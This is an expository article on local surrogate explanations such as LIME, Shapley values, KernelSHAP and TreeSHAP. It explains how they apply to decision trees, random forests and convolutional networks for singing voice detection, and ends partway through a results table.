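# Local surrogate explanations: from decision trees and random forests to deep neural networks

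## Local surrogate explanations and the models they explain

A local surrogate explanation is an account of a single prediction by a machine learning model. To produce one, an analyst makes many altered copies of one input, records the model's output on each copy, and fits a second, much simpler model to those outputs. The simple model is the surrogate. It is usually a short list of weights, one for each part of the input, and a person can read it where the original model is too large to read. The best-known method of this kind is LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* By January 2025 more than 21,000 papers had cited it, according to Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025), in *Which LIME should I trust?*

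Researchers have applied LIME to decision trees, random forests and deep neural networks. A program can also compute exact explanations from the structure of a tree or forest, but generally not from that of a deep network. Explanation methods that rely on tree structure therefore need a substitute for deep networks, while researchers can use other methods unchanged.

### Trees, forests and networks

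A classifier is a program that assigns inputs to classes, usually by giving each class a probability. Its behaviour depends on internal numbers learned from labelled examples. In a decision tree, each branching point compares one feature (a measured property of the input) with a threshold and sends the input left or right, until it reaches a leaf that holds the prediction. A random forest averages the predictions of many trees, each grown from a different random draw of training examples and features.

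In a deep neural network, the input passes through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by learned weights, adds them up and applies a simple non-linear function. A convolutional neural network (CNN) slides small grids of weights across a picture-like input, so the same pattern produces the same response wherever it occurs. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2019) counts deep networks as black boxes because they can have hundreds of layers and millions of parameters. Even a nine-layer network, such as the audio classifier described below, has no branches or chain of rules that a person could follow.

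A transparent model, the opposite of a black box, is one that a person can understand without further help. A small decision tree is transparent. As Lundberg and Lee (2017) write in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, the "best explanation of a simple model is the model itself". A random forest is not transparent, even though each of its trees is, because nobody can hold sixty-four paths in mind at once and average their predictions.

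A decision tree can be transparent and still be hard to interpret if its features mean little to a person. *Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations for Music Content Analysis* (Mishra, Sturm and Dixon, 2017) describes a tree that classifies sound by its mel-frequency cepstral coefficients, which summarize the shape of a sound's spectrum in a few numbers. Anyone can trace the tree's path to a prediction, for example that a sound belongs to class A because coefficient 0 is below one threshold and coefficient 3 is below another. The path doesn't show what the sound was like. Although low coefficients relate to broad spectral shape and high ones to fine detail such as pitch, a combination of several coefficients and thresholds has no obvious audible meaning. It can therefore be useful to explain even a tree in terms of something else, such as stretches of time that a person can listen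 to.

An explanation is post-hoc if an analyst produces it after training, without changing the model. It is local if it concerns one prediction, and global if it concerns the model's behaviour over a whole dataset. Local and global explanations can differ considerably, since a feature that matters on average may have no effect on a particular prediction. Knab and colleagues also distinguish model-specific methods, which work only on a certain type of model because they rely on its internals, from model-agnostic methods, which need only inputs and outputs. LIME is post-hoc, local and model-agnostic.

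### Singing voice detection

Researchers have used LIME on audio tasks from music tagging to recommendation, but singing voice detection is the one they have repeatedly used to test LIME itself. The task is to decide whether a short excerpt of music contains singing. A listener can mark where in a song the singing starts and stops. The usual dataset is Jamendo, which has 93 songs with such markings, split into 61 for training, 16 for validation and 16 for testing.

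The networks for this task receive a mel-spectrogram, a picture of sound energy over time and frequency. To make one, a program cuts the recording into short overlapping frames and measures the energy at each frequency in each frame. It then pools the frequencies into bands that are narrow at the low end and wide at the high end, roughly as human hearing separates them, and puts the energies on a logarithmic scale. *On the Veracity of Local, Model-agnostic Explanations in Audio Classification* (Praher, Prinz and colleagues, 2021) used 80 bands and started a new frame about every 14 milliseconds. Its network took 115 frames at a time, or about 1.6 seconds of sound, so each input was a grid of 9,200 numbers.

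The output is a single probability for the middle of the excerpt only, and the 57 frames on either side are context. Mishra, Benetos and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Local Explanations for Machine Listening*, trained a nine-layer CNN of this type that misclassified 8.4% of the Jamendo test data. However, an error rate does not show which part of the 1.6 seconds produced a given probability, or whether that part contained a voice.

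### LIME step by step

Suppose the network gives an excerpt a probability of 0.9 for singing. LIME explains that number in six steps.

1. Choose the interpretable components, the parts of the input to keep or remove as a whole. In a text they can be words, and in an image patches of similar pixels. For the excerpt, take ten segments of equal length.
2. Draw masks at random. A mask is a vector of ones and zeros, one entry per component. The mask (1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1) keeps eight segments and removes the second and the seventh.
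3. Build a masked copy of the excerpt for each mask. A network of this kind accepts only inputs of a fixed size, so nothing can really disappear. Some other content, the fill, takes the place of each removed segment: zeros, say, or an average value.
4. Run the network on every masked copy and record the probability.
5. Give each copy a weight that is larger the closer its mask is to the original, in which every entry is 1.
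6. Fit the surrogate to the recorded probabilities by weighted regression, and read off its coefficients.

The surrogate is most often a linear function of the mask:

$$g(z') = b + \sum_{i=1}^{d} w_i z'_i$$

Here $z'$ is a mask, $d$ is the number of components, $z'_i$ is 1 if component $i$ is present and 0 if it is not, $b$ is a constant and $w_i$ is the weight of component $i$. A weight of 0.3 on the fourth segment means that its presence raises the surrogate's estimate of the singing probability by 0.3. A negative weight means that the segment counts against singing. The fit picks the values of $b$ and $w_i$ that make the following loss as small as possible:

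$$\mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) = \sum_{(z, z') \in \mathcal{Z}} \pi_x(z') \, \big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2$$

In this formula $f$ is the explained model and $x$ is the original input. $\mathcal{Z}$ is the collection of samples, each of which pairs a mask $z'$ with the masked copy $z$ built from it. The squared term is the gap between the network's output on the copy and the surrogate's estimate from the mask. The factor $\pi_x(z')$ is the proximity kernel, which does the weighting in step 5:

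$$\pi_x(z') = \exp\left(-\frac{D(x', z')^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

In the formula above, $D$ is a distance, $x'$ is the mask of all ones, and $\sigma$, the kernel width, sets how fast the weight falls off with distance. Praher and colleagues divided their spectrograms into 20 blocks and used the cosine distance with a width of 0.25. A copy that lacks one block then has a weight of 0.99, one that lacks ten has 0.25, and one with a single block left has less than 0.0001. LIME is "local" in the sense that copies that keep most of the input dominate the fit.

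Praher and colleagues found two differences between the original paper and the software that people run. The paper omits the constant $b$, which the code fits, and it measures distance between the inputs themselves, whereas the code measures distance between masks. The formulas here follow the code.

LIME adds a complexity penalty $\Omega(g)$ to the loss because a surrogate with hundreds of non-zero weights would explain little. Ribeiro and colleagues capped the number of non-zero weights at $K$. Their procedure selects $K$ components with the lasso, a form of regression that pushes small weights to zero, and then refits their weights by least squares. The surrogate need not be linear. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) describes decision trees as a typical alternative, so in this literature a tree may be the model being explained or the explanation.

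Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged two limits of the scheme. If a model labels photographs "retro" because of their sepia tone, a list of present and absent patches cannot show this, because the tone covers the whole image. And if the model is strongly non-linear even close to the input, there may be no linear surrogate that describes it well.

### The Shapley value

The weights of a LIME surrogate depend on the kernel, and nothing in the method singles out one kernel as correct. The Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games, assigns credit by a fixed rule instead. Imagine adding the components to an empty input one at a time and noting how much the output changes when component $i$ arrives. The change depends on which components are already there, so the rule averages over every possible order:

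$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d - |S| - 1)!}{d!} \, \big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

Here $N$ is the set of all $d$ components, $S$ runs over the subsets that leave out $i$, and $|S|$ is the number of components in $S$. The value $v(S)$ is the model's output when only the components in $S$ are present. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the components in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$.

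For example, if an input has two components, A and B, the model's output might be 0.1 with both removed, 0.5 with only A present, 0.3 with only B, and 0.9 with both. A adds 0.4 if it comes first and 0.6 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.5. B adds 0.2 if it comes first and 0.4 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.3. The two values sum to 0.8, which is the difference between the output with both components and the output with neither.

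Lundberg and Lee ask three properties of an explanation. Local accuracy requires that the credits add up in this way. Missingness requires that a component absent from the input receives no credit. Consistency requires that if a model changes so that a component contributes at least as much as before in every combination, its credit does not fall. Lundberg and Lee show that among explanations that are linear in the mask, only the Shapley values have all three properties. LIME's surrogate is also linear in the mask, but its usual kernel does not produce Shapley values. Lundberg and Lee derive a kernel that makes the same kind of regression produce them, and the resulting method is KernelSHAP.

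The proof establishes how to divide the credit once $v$ is fixed, but $v$ must still be chosen, and for a network $v(S)$ depends on the content that replaces the removed components. The sum can also take a lot of computation. Ten segments have 1,024 subsets, which a computer can run through easily, but 24 blocks have almost 17 million. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) states that exact computation is generally feasible only where the model has structure that an algorithm can exploit, and lists trees, linear models and a few special kinds of network. For other models, analysts estimate the sum.

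### Fidelity, faithfulness and stability

Three properties with similar names describe how good such an explanation is. Fidelity is how closely the surrogate reproduces the explained model's outputs on masked copies of the input. The usual measure is R², the share of the variation in those outputs that the surrogate accounts for, where 1 is perfect. Faithfulness is whether the components that the explanation highlights are the ones the model used. Stability is whether repeated runs, or runs on nearly identical inputs, give the same explanation.

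An explanation can have perfect fidelity and stability and still rank the wrong segment first, as an invented example shows. An excerpt has singing in segment 3 and only guitar in segment 7, and the fill is noise. The network's output for singing is 0.9 on the original, 0.7 when noise replaces segment 3, 0.5 when noise replaces segment 7, and 0.3 when noise replaces both. The other segments make no difference. The surrogate $0.3 + 0.2z'_3 + 0.4z'_7$ matches every one of these outputs, so R² is 1, and any run with a reasonable number of masks will find it. It ranks the guitar first. But suppose the output stays at 0.9 when silence or another guitar phrase replaces segment 7. Then the guitar never supported the prediction. The output fell because noise counts as evidence against singing in this network, and the original recording contained no noise.

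A surrogate can also be stable without being faithful to the model. Suppose a network outputs 1 when segments 1 and 2 are both present or both missing, and 0 when only one is present. If all masks are weighted equally, the best linear surrogate is the constant 0.5, with a weight of zero on each segment. This surrogate is the same every time, but it explains none of the variation in the network's output.

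Explanations can be almost perfectly stable in practice if there are few components. In *Towards Musically Meaningful Explanations Using Source Separation*, Haunschmid, Manilow and Widmer (2020) used four to six estimated instruments per recording as components, so they could query all 16 to 64 masks instead of sampling them. This removes sampling error but not the other sources of error.

Fidelity is easy to report because fitting the regression already produces it, as R². Praher and colleagues tested it on altered excerpts for which they knew the one block that had changed the prediction. Explanations that found the block had only slightly higher fidelity on average than explanations that missed it. The two ranges overlapped heavily, so a user could not have told the two kinds of explanation apart by R² alone.

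### What carries over to a network

Ribeiro and colleagues designed LIME from the start to explain any classifier, and their first paper applies it to Inception, Google's image recognition network, as well as to simpler models. The code needs a function that accepts an input and returns a probability, and it runs unchanged whether that function uses a tree or a network. The difference a user notices is the waiting time. In 2016, an explanation using 5,000 masks for a forest of 1,000 trees took under three seconds on a laptop, while one for Inception took around ten minutes.

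The evidence that LIME works transfers less easily to deep networks. Ribeiro and colleagues measured faithfulness on two kinds of interpretable model, sparse logistic regression and decision trees. They trained these on reviews of books and DVDs so that no prediction used more than ten words. They therefore knew which words each model had used, and LIME recovered over 90% of those words. This is a good test, but nobody can run it in that form on a deep network, because there is no list of the features the network used. Their simulated tests of user trust covered logistic regression, nearest neighbours, support vector machines and random forests. For Inception, they showed explanations of one photograph and observed that these looked natural. Even their well-known classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background was a logistic regression, trained on features from an early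 layer of Inception.

Settings may also fail to transfer, even between networks with the same architecture. In 2017 Mishra and colleagues judged 1,000 masks a good compromise between stability and computing time for a singing voice CNN. For the 2020 study, they retrained the same architecture in different software, divided the excerpts into segments of time rather than blocks of time and frequency, and tested many more excerpts. The explanations then stabilized only at 50,000 masks or more. Anyone who reused the earlier setting would have got explanations that changed from run to run, with no error message to warn them.

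Some methods depend on the structure of trees and cannot run on a CNN. Path contributions credit each feature with the changes in the prediction along the branch that an input follows, and a network has no such branch. TreeSHAP, the algorithm in *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019), computes exact Shapley values quickly by working through the branches and leaves.

An analyst can explain a network's prediction in three ways: by running the same black-box procedure that works on trees, by replacing the tree-specific algorithm with one that uses the network's internals, or by fitting a tree ensemble to the network's outputs on masked inputs and explaining the ensemble.

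The black-box procedure, LIME or KernelSHAP, uses only the network's outputs, so it also works on a model that the analyst can query but not inspect. It requires one run of the network for every masked copy, and the analyst still has to make all the choices above (components, fill, kernel, number of masks) for the particular network.

DeepSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee proposed in the same paper as KernelSHAP, uses the network's internals. It builds on DeepLIFT, which compares the network's response to an input with its response to a neutral reference input and passes the difference backwards, layer by layer, to the individual input values. DeepSHAP does this with references that stand for the average input, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes the result as an approximation of Shapley values. Like TreeSHAP, it exploits the model's structure, but it lacks TreeSHAP's exactness.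 Lundberg and Lee derive the connection to Shapley values by assuming that the input features are independent and the network is linear, although deep networks are nonlinear and useful largely for that reason.

TreeSHAP can also be applied to a neural network indirectly, by fitting a tree ensemble to the network's outputs. The analyst queries the network on masked copies of the input, as in LIME, but trains boosted trees on the results instead of a linear surrogate. (In boosting, each new tree corrects the errors of the trees before it.) A mask reaches a given leaf only if it keeps certain components and removes certain others. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026) uses this condition to derive a formula for each leaf's contribution, and a program can add up these contributions in a single pass. *SurrogateSHAP* (2026) uses boosted trees and TreeSHAP to divide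 credit for a text-to-image model among the contributors of its training data. Because it removes contributors rather than parts of an input, its results are not direct evidence about explanations of single predictions. Shapley values computed this way are exact for the trees, but their accuracy for the network depends on how well the trees fit its outputs. *SurrogateSHAP* cites work by Witter and colleagues that uses further random sampling to correct for what the trees miss.

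## What can be computed exactly for a tree or a forest

A decision tree makes each prediction by following a single path from root to leaf, and a program can inspect every split on that path. The program can therefore divide the credit for the prediction among the features without drawing random masks, and it gets the same result on every run. For a forest, it explains each tree separately and averages the results.

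A very small tree is enough to show how the methods work and why they can disagree. Its inputs are two components, each present or absent. It outputs 0.9 if both are present and 0.1 otherwise. The root splits on component 1. If component 1 is absent, the path ends in a leaf with the value 0.1. If it is present, the tree splits on component 2, with a leaf of 0.9 for present and 0.1 for absent. The prediction to explain is the 0.9 for an input with both components.

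### Path contributions

One way to explain the 0.9 is to start from the tree's average output and follow the input down its path. The average at each node covers only the training examples that reach it, so it changes from node to node. A feature's path contribution is the sum of these changes at splits on that feature.

Suppose the training data contain all four masks equally often. The average at the root is (0.9 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1)/4 = 0.3. Below the first split, only the masks with component 1 remain, and their average is 0.5. The final leaf has a value of 0.9. Component 1 gets credit for the increase of 0.2 from 0.3 to 0.5, and component 2 for the increase of 0.4 from 0.5 to 0.9.

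The two components play the same role in the tree's output, yet component 2 gets twice the credit. If the tree split on component 2 first, its output for each mask would stay the same, but the two contributions would swap. *Explainable AI for Trees*, which calls these numbers Saabas values after the author of the original, unpublished proposal, reports that they are strongly biased against features near the root. The bias grows with depth. If a tree outputs 1 only when ten components are all present, and all masks are equally likely, the first split gets a credit of 1/1,024 and the tenth gets 1/2. The values can also mislead when used to compare models, because a change that makes a tree depend more on a feature can lower that feature's contribution.

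A forest reduces this problem because its trees split in different orders. *Explainable AI for Trees* proves that with binary features, the path contributions converge to Shapley values as the number of trees approaches infinity, provided that every tree is fully grown and its splits are chosen at random. Real forests are finite, and training tends to put the most useful features near the root, where path contributions give them the least credit in a tree like this one.

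### Shapley values for the same tree

A component's Shapley value is its average contribution over all orders in which the components can arrive. This tree has two components, so there are two orders. Component 1 raises the average output from 0.3 to 0.5 if it arrives first, and from 0.5 to 0.9 if it arrives after component 2. Its Shapley value is the mean of 0.2 and 0.4, which is 0.3. By symmetry, component 2 also gets 0.3.

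That calculation assumes that a component not yet added is equally likely to be present or absent. An analyst can instead treat it as absent, so the calculation starts from an input with neither component. The output is then 0.1 with neither component, 0.1 with either one alone and 0.9 with both. Each component raises the output by 0 if it is added first and by 0.8 if it is added second, so each gets the average, 0.4.

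| Method | Starting point | Component 1 | Component 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path contributions, all masks equally likely | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Shapley values, all masks equally likely | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Shapley values, all-absent reference | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Path contributions and the Shapley values in the row below them use the same averages. They differ only because path contributions are computed for a single order, the one in which the tree splits. The gap between 0.2 and 0.4 therefore comes from the tree's layout and has no bearing on its behaviour. The change from 0.3 to 0.4 comes from using a different baseline. Both numbers are correct, but 0.3 is a share of the output's excess over the average of 0.3, while 0.4 is a share of its excess over the 0.1 that the tree gives for an empty input. Masked copies with a fixed fill also compare the output with the one for an empty input.

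Even when computed correctly, Shapley values merge a feature's own effect with a share of its joint effects with other features. Liu, Steensgaard and colleagues (2024) object to them on this ground in *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees*. In the tree that needs both components, the own effects are zero and the joint effect is 0.8, half of it credited to each component. Another tree outputs 0.1 for an empty input, 0.5 if one component is present and 0.9 if both are. Against the all-absent reference, its Shapley values are also 0.4 and 0.4, although each component has an effect by itself. SHAP interaction values, which *Explainable AI for Trees* introduced, report the two kinds of effect separately. With the original algorithm, they take longer to compute than Shapley values by a factor of the number of features.

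### How TreeSHAP works

Two components have four subsets. One of the models in *Explainable AI for Trees* predicts mortality from 79 features, which have about 6 × 10²³ subsets, so a program cannot go through them one by one. TreeSHAP gets round this because every leaf of a tree is a box: it accepts a certain range of values for each feature, independently of the others. Liu and colleagues write the average output, when the features in S keep their values and the rest vary, as a sum over leaves:

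$$v(S) = \sum_{j=1}^{L} c_j \; \mathbb{1}\big[x_S \in A_j(S)\big] \; \hat{P}\big(X_{\bar S} \in A_j(\bar S)\big)$$

Here $L$ is the number of leaves and $c_j$ is the value of leaf $j$. The middle factor is 1 if the input's values for the features in $S$ lie within the leaf's ranges, and 0 otherwise. The last factor is the share of background examples whose other features lie within the leaf's ranges. Because the formula is a sum over leaves, a program can process one leaf at a time.

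The default version of TreeSHAP approximates the last factor from the tree itself. At a split on a feature in $S$, it follows the branch that the input takes. At a split on any other feature, it follows both branches and weights each by the proportion of training examples that went that way. Mitchell, Frank and Holmes (2020) call this cover weighting in *GPUTreeShap*.

Repeating the procedure for each subset would still take exponential time, so TreeSHAP sends all subsets down the tree together. For every feature on the path so far, it stores the fraction of the flow that continues down this branch if the feature is in $S$ and the fraction that continues if it is not. It also stores the weighted proportion of subsets of each size that reach the current node, because the Shapley formula weights a subset by its size. At a leaf, the algorithm removes each feature on the path in turn, calculates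 how the flow into the leaf changes when that feature joins $S$, multiplies the change by the leaf's value and adds the result to the feature's credit.

TreeSHAP runs in $O(TLD^2)$ time for $T$ trees with at most $L$ leaves each and a maximum depth of $D$, while computing the Shapley formula directly for $M$ features takes $O(TLM2^M)$. With 1,000 trees of 64 leaves and depth 6, $TLD^2$ is about 2.3 million, whether the data have 20 features or 2,000. *Explainable AI for Trees* estimates that sampling methods would have needed almost two days of processor time to produce low-variance explanations of its kidney disease data, which have 333 features. TreeSHAP can still be a bottleneck with large ensembles. Mitchell and colleagues note that it sometimes takes longer than training the model. They ran it up to 19 times faster on a graphics processor than on a 40-core computer by giving each root-to-leaf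 path its own group of threads.

TreeSHAP assigns credit to the tree's own input features. For the tree that classifies sound by mel-frequency cepstral coefficients, it can compute the exact credit of coefficient 3, but not of the fourth tenth of a second. Removing a stretch of sound changes many coefficients at once, and no single split in the tree corresponds to it. Computing credit for stretches of time still requires masked copies, even though the model is a tree.

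### Path-dependent and interventional values

The default version's results are called path-dependent because its weights come from the path. When features are correlated, these results can vary with the layout of the tree. *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues, 2020) uses a small dataset to show that cover weighting does not compute the conditional expectation it was meant to. The dataset has six training examples: two with both components, two with neither, one with only component 1, and one with only component 2. For the tree that needs both components, cover weighting gives components 1 and 2 Shapley values of 0.33 and 0.20 if the root splits on component 1, but 0.20 and 0.33 if it splits on component 2, even though the two trees have identical outputs.

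The difference arises because, when the root splits on component 1, the correlation between the components affects only one of the two averages. When only component 1 is in $S$, the algorithm follows the branch where it is present. Two of the three examples there contain component 2, so the average output is 0.63. When only component 2 is in $S$, the algorithm weights the branches at the root equally, because the examples divide equally between them, and the average is 0.5.

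Liu and colleagues prove that path-dependent values can fail to converge to the correct values however large the background sample is. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) presents two trees that compute the same function and fit the data almost equally well, but for which path-dependent TreeSHAP ranks different features first on a non-negligible part of the data.

The interventional version of TreeSHAP avoids this by filling in the features outside $S$ with values from background examples, regardless of the values in $S$. For the six examples above, it gives each component 0.27, whichever component the tree splits on first. KernelSHAP also approximates interventional values in practice, according to *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020).

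The algorithm compares the input with one background example at a time. Where both take the same branch at a split, the feature makes no difference there. Where they part, it explores both branches and notes whether each one needs the feature's value from the input or from the background example. A given leaf then receives the mixed input for exactly one combination of such choices, which is why *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (2022) describes each path as an AND function. If the path involves $V$ such features and needs $U$ of them from the input, a leaf with value $c$ adds the following to the credit of each of those $U$ features:

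$$c \, \frac{(U-1)! \, (V-U)!}{V!}$$

From each of the other $V-U$ features it subtracts

$$c \, \frac{U! \, (V-U-1)!}{V!}$$

With the all-absent input as the background example, the tree that needs both components works out like this:

- The leaf for "component 1 absent" needs component 1 from the background, so it subtracts 0.1 from the credit of component 1.
- The leaf for "component 1 present, component 2 absent" adds 0.05 to component 1 and subtracts 0.05 from component 2.
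- The leaf for "both present" adds 0.45 to each.

The totals are 0.4 and 0.4, as in the table.

The running time is $O(TRL)$ for $R$ background examples. *Explainable AI for Trees* used $R = 200$. A small background sample makes the averages inaccurate, and a large one makes the computation slow. Liu and colleagues ease this trade-off with an algorithm that processes the background data once in advance, so the running time depends on the sum of the numbers of background and explained examples instead of their product. With a single fixed reference, such as an input in which everything is absent, $R$ is 1 and there is no sampling error.

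### Rules and sufficient sets

A path also gives an explanation in words, such as "if components 1 and 2 are present, the output is 0.9." Such a rule is exact because every input that satisfies it gets the same output. Several splits on one numerical feature combine into a single range, so the rule needs at most one condition per feature.

The path may contain conditions that don't affect the output, for example when both branches of a split lead to the same result. A minimal sufficient set leaves these out. It is a set of features whose values guarantee the output whatever values the other features take, and removing any feature from the set would lose that guarantee. For a single tree, a program can find one by starting with the features on the path and trying to drop each in turn. After each attempt, it follows both branches at every split on a dropped feature and checks that all the leaves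 it reaches give the same output. There may be several such sets. If both components of the example are absent, the absence of either one guarantees 0.1, but a tree that splits on component 1 first shows only the rule about component 1.

For a single prediction, a forest yields one rule per tree, so 64 trees of depth ten can produce 640 conditions. Merging these feature by feature shortens the list, but each merged range must satisfy every tree's conditions on that feature, so it becomes narrow and the rule covers hardly any other inputs. The merged rule is also stricter than necessary, because the forest's decision often stays the same when a few trees change their output.

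Finding a minimal sufficient set of features to shorten the rule is much harder for a forest than for a tree, because the program must consider which combinations of leaves, one from each tree, a single input can reach. If dropping some features makes two leaves reachable in each of 64 trees, there are up to 2⁶⁴ combinations. Methods such as Anchors therefore fit an approximate rule to the model's outputs near the input.

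### Where exact computation becomes infeasible

Whether Shapley values are tractable depends on the model, the value function $v(S)$ and the assumed distribution of the data. A problem is tractable if an algorithm can solve it in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. No one knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-hard problem, and most researchers believe none exists. A #P-hard problem is at least as hard as counting all the solutions to such a problem.

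Van den Broeck and colleagues use the conditional expectation as the value function, which is the model's average output over inputs that agree with the explained input on $S$. They first show that, when features are independent, computing Shapley values is exactly as hard as computing the model's average output. Shapley values add up to the prediction minus the average output, so subtracting their sum from the prediction gives the average. Conversely, the Shapley values can be recovered by computing the average several times with altered feature probabilities and solving a set of linear equations.

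The average output of a tree is easy to compute by multiplying each leaf's value by the probability of reaching it and adding up the products. A forest's average is the mean of its trees' averages. Computing the average is #P-hard even for a single neuron with a sigmoid function, which squeezes a weighted sum into the range from 0 to 1. Van den Broeck and colleagues prove this by choosing the neuron's weights to match a list of whole numbers. The average output can then be used to count the ways to divide the list into two groups with equal sums, a known hard counting problem. Any sigmoid network can contain such a neuron, so computing the average is #P-hard for sigmoid networks too.

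A sigmoid neuron is the same thing as logistic regression. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (Belle and Papantonis, 2020) classes logistic regression as transparent and tree ensembles as opaque. How easily a person can read a model is therefore separate from how easily it can be explained exactly with Shapley values. Exact Shapley values are hard to compute for logistic regression because of the sigmoid, but they are easy to compute for the weighted sum inside it.

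Independence is a strong assumption, and without it conditional Shapley values are hard to compute exactly, even for trees. Van den Broeck and colleagues show that the problem is #P-hard when the distribution is a dataset with each row equally likely, even for a model that returns the value of one feature. If, as is widely believed, #P-hard problems have no polynomial-time algorithm, then no modification of TreeSHAP can compute conditional values exactly in polynomial time.

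Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025) compare three value functions in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values*. The baseline version replaces the features outside $S$ with one fixed reference, like the fixed fill in a masked copy. The interventional version draws replacements from a distribution, and the conditional version is the one described above. The table combines their results with those of Van den Broeck and colleagues.

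| Model | Baseline | Interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree, or ensemble that averages its trees | Polynomial | Polynomial | Polynomial for independent features, hard for a dataset |
| Ensemble that takes a majority vote | Hard | Hard | Hard |
| Sigmoid network | Hard | Hard | Hard |

The polynomial-time results for interventional values hold for independent features, for datasets and for hidden Markov models, which describe sequences by unobserved states that generate the observed values. The table also separates forests that average probabilities from forests that take a majority vote. The Shapley values of an average are the average of the Shapley values, so they are no harder in principle to compute for an averaging forest than for its trees. This shortcut doesn't work for a majority vote, because the forest applies a threshold after adding up the trees' votes.

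Marzouk and colleagues prove that Shapley values are hard to compute for voting forests by encoding a logic puzzle in such a forest. The puzzle asks whether some assignment of true and false satisfies every clause in a list. Each clause gets a small tree that votes 1 if the clause holds and an extra "switch" feature is on. They add enough trees that always vote 0 for the forest to output 1 only when every clause tree votes 1. Against a reference of all zeros, the switch has a positive Shapley value exactly when the puzzle has a solution, and deciding whether it has one is NP-hard. The same forest shows why sufficient sets are hard to check, because "switch on" guarantees an output of 0 exactly when the puzzle has no solution.

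For networks, the proof uses weighted voting. Suppose four parties in a parliament have 26, 26, 26 and 21 seats, and a motion needs 50 votes. Any two of the larger parties can pass it, but the smallest party never changes the outcome, because it and one larger party have only 47 votes together. Its Shapley value is therefore zero, although it has about a fifth of the seats. No one knows a fast general method for detecting such powerless parties, and a small sigmoid network can imitate any such vote closely enough for its Shapley values to show which parties are powerless. This result concerns the baseline version, so replacing the data distribution with a single fixed fill does not make the computation tractable for networks.

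*SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (2025) examines which properties of a network make its exact Shapley values hard to compute. Its results are for binarized networks, whose weights and activations take only two values. For these networks, computing Shapley values becomes tractable if both width and sparsity (how few connections each neuron has) are fixed, but limiting depth alone does not help. The result does not apply directly to audio CNNs, which use real-valued weights, but it does suggest that having few layers is not enough to make a network easy to explain.

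All these results describe how worst-case computation grows with the number of features, so they do not rule out exact answers for small problems. With ten segments and a fixed fill, an analyst can run a network on every masked copy and get exact baseline Shapley values.

### Testing LIME against known answers

In the review experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues, LIME found over 90% of the words that the decision trees and sparse logistic regressions had used. This figure measures recall, the share of the used features that appear in the explanation, regardless of how much credit each receives. In the tree that needs both components, an explanation with credits of 0.2 and 0.4 scores 100%, and so does one with 0.4 and 0.4. LIME's own weights for this tree can vary widely with the proximity kernel. If all four masks count equally, the best linear surrogate gives each component 0.4, but if the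 kernel puts almost no weight on the empty mask, the weights approach 0.8 each. Both results would score 100% on recall, so the 90% figure is evidence that LIME finds the right words but not that it weights them correctly.

Exact Shapley values allow a stricter test of methods that estimate them by sampling. *Explainable AI for Trees* used the interventional algorithm to compute exact values for a model of kidney disease, then measured the error of KernelSHAP and another sampling method as the number of samples grew. It also compared explanations with human judgement. Thirty-three people divided a "sickness score" among fever, cough and headache. The scores came from trees with two levels of splits, and one tree added a large bonus only if fever and cough occurred together. Methods that compute Shapley values agreed with the participants' consensus in all twelve cases, while path contributions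 differed from it in several.

We can repeat the comparison with exact values for a deep network only if there are few enough components to run the network on every mask. Even then, the comparison checks the estimate only for one chosen way of filling in the masked components.

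## One method applied to a tree, a forest and a convolutional network

In 2017 Mishra and colleagues used LIME to find out which parts of a sound influenced the output of three singing voice detectors: a decision tree, a random forest and a CNN. Their version, SoundLIME (SLIME), applies LIME to components cut from a sound along the time axis, the frequency axis or both. They used time segments for the tree and the forest, and time-frequency blocks for the network. They published code for both kinds of explanation, and Mishra's doctoral thesis, *Interpretable Machine Learning for Machine Listening* (2020), gives details that the paper omits.

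### From one second of sound to 120 numbers

The tree and the forest receive the same 120 numbers for each one-second excerpt, all derived from its mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs). To compute them, a program cuts the excerpt into frames of 200 ms, starting a new frame every 100 ms, and measures the energy of each frame in 30 mel bands. It takes the logarithm of each energy and then applies a discrete cosine transform, which describes a curve as a sum of cosine waves. Apart from a scaling factor, coefficient $k$ is

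$$c_k = \sum_{m=1}^{30} \log(E_m)\,\cos\!\left(\frac{\pi k (m - \tfrac{1}{2})}{30}\right)$$

where $E_m$ is the energy in band $m$ and $k$ runs from 0 to 29. For $k = 0$ every cosine equals 1, so the coefficient adds up the log energies and roughly tracks loudness. For $k = 1$ the cosine falls from about 1 in the lowest band to about −1 in the highest, so the coefficient is large when low frequencies dominate. Higher coefficients compare narrower groups of bands.

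The program also records how fast each coefficient is changing, which makes 60 numbers per frame. It then takes the median and standard deviation of each number over the frames of the excerpt. (The paper gives five frames and the thesis ten, which fits a new frame every 100 ms.) Neither statistic depends on the order of the frames, so no threshold in the tree can refer to a particular moment in the excerpt. SLIME therefore has to mask the recording itself.

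Mishra and colleagues trained both models on the Jamendo training songs. The tree is eight levels deep, and the forest has 64 trees of depth 16. The CNN is a published detector by Schlüter and Grill with about 1.4 million learned parameters. The table gives Mishra's results on the test songs.

| | Tree | Forest | CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 71.4% | 76.3% | 91.9% |
| Share of singing excerpts labelled "singing" | 80.7% | 87.6% | 92.6% |
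| Share of other excerpts labelled "no singing" | 57.7% | 59.5% | 91.2% |

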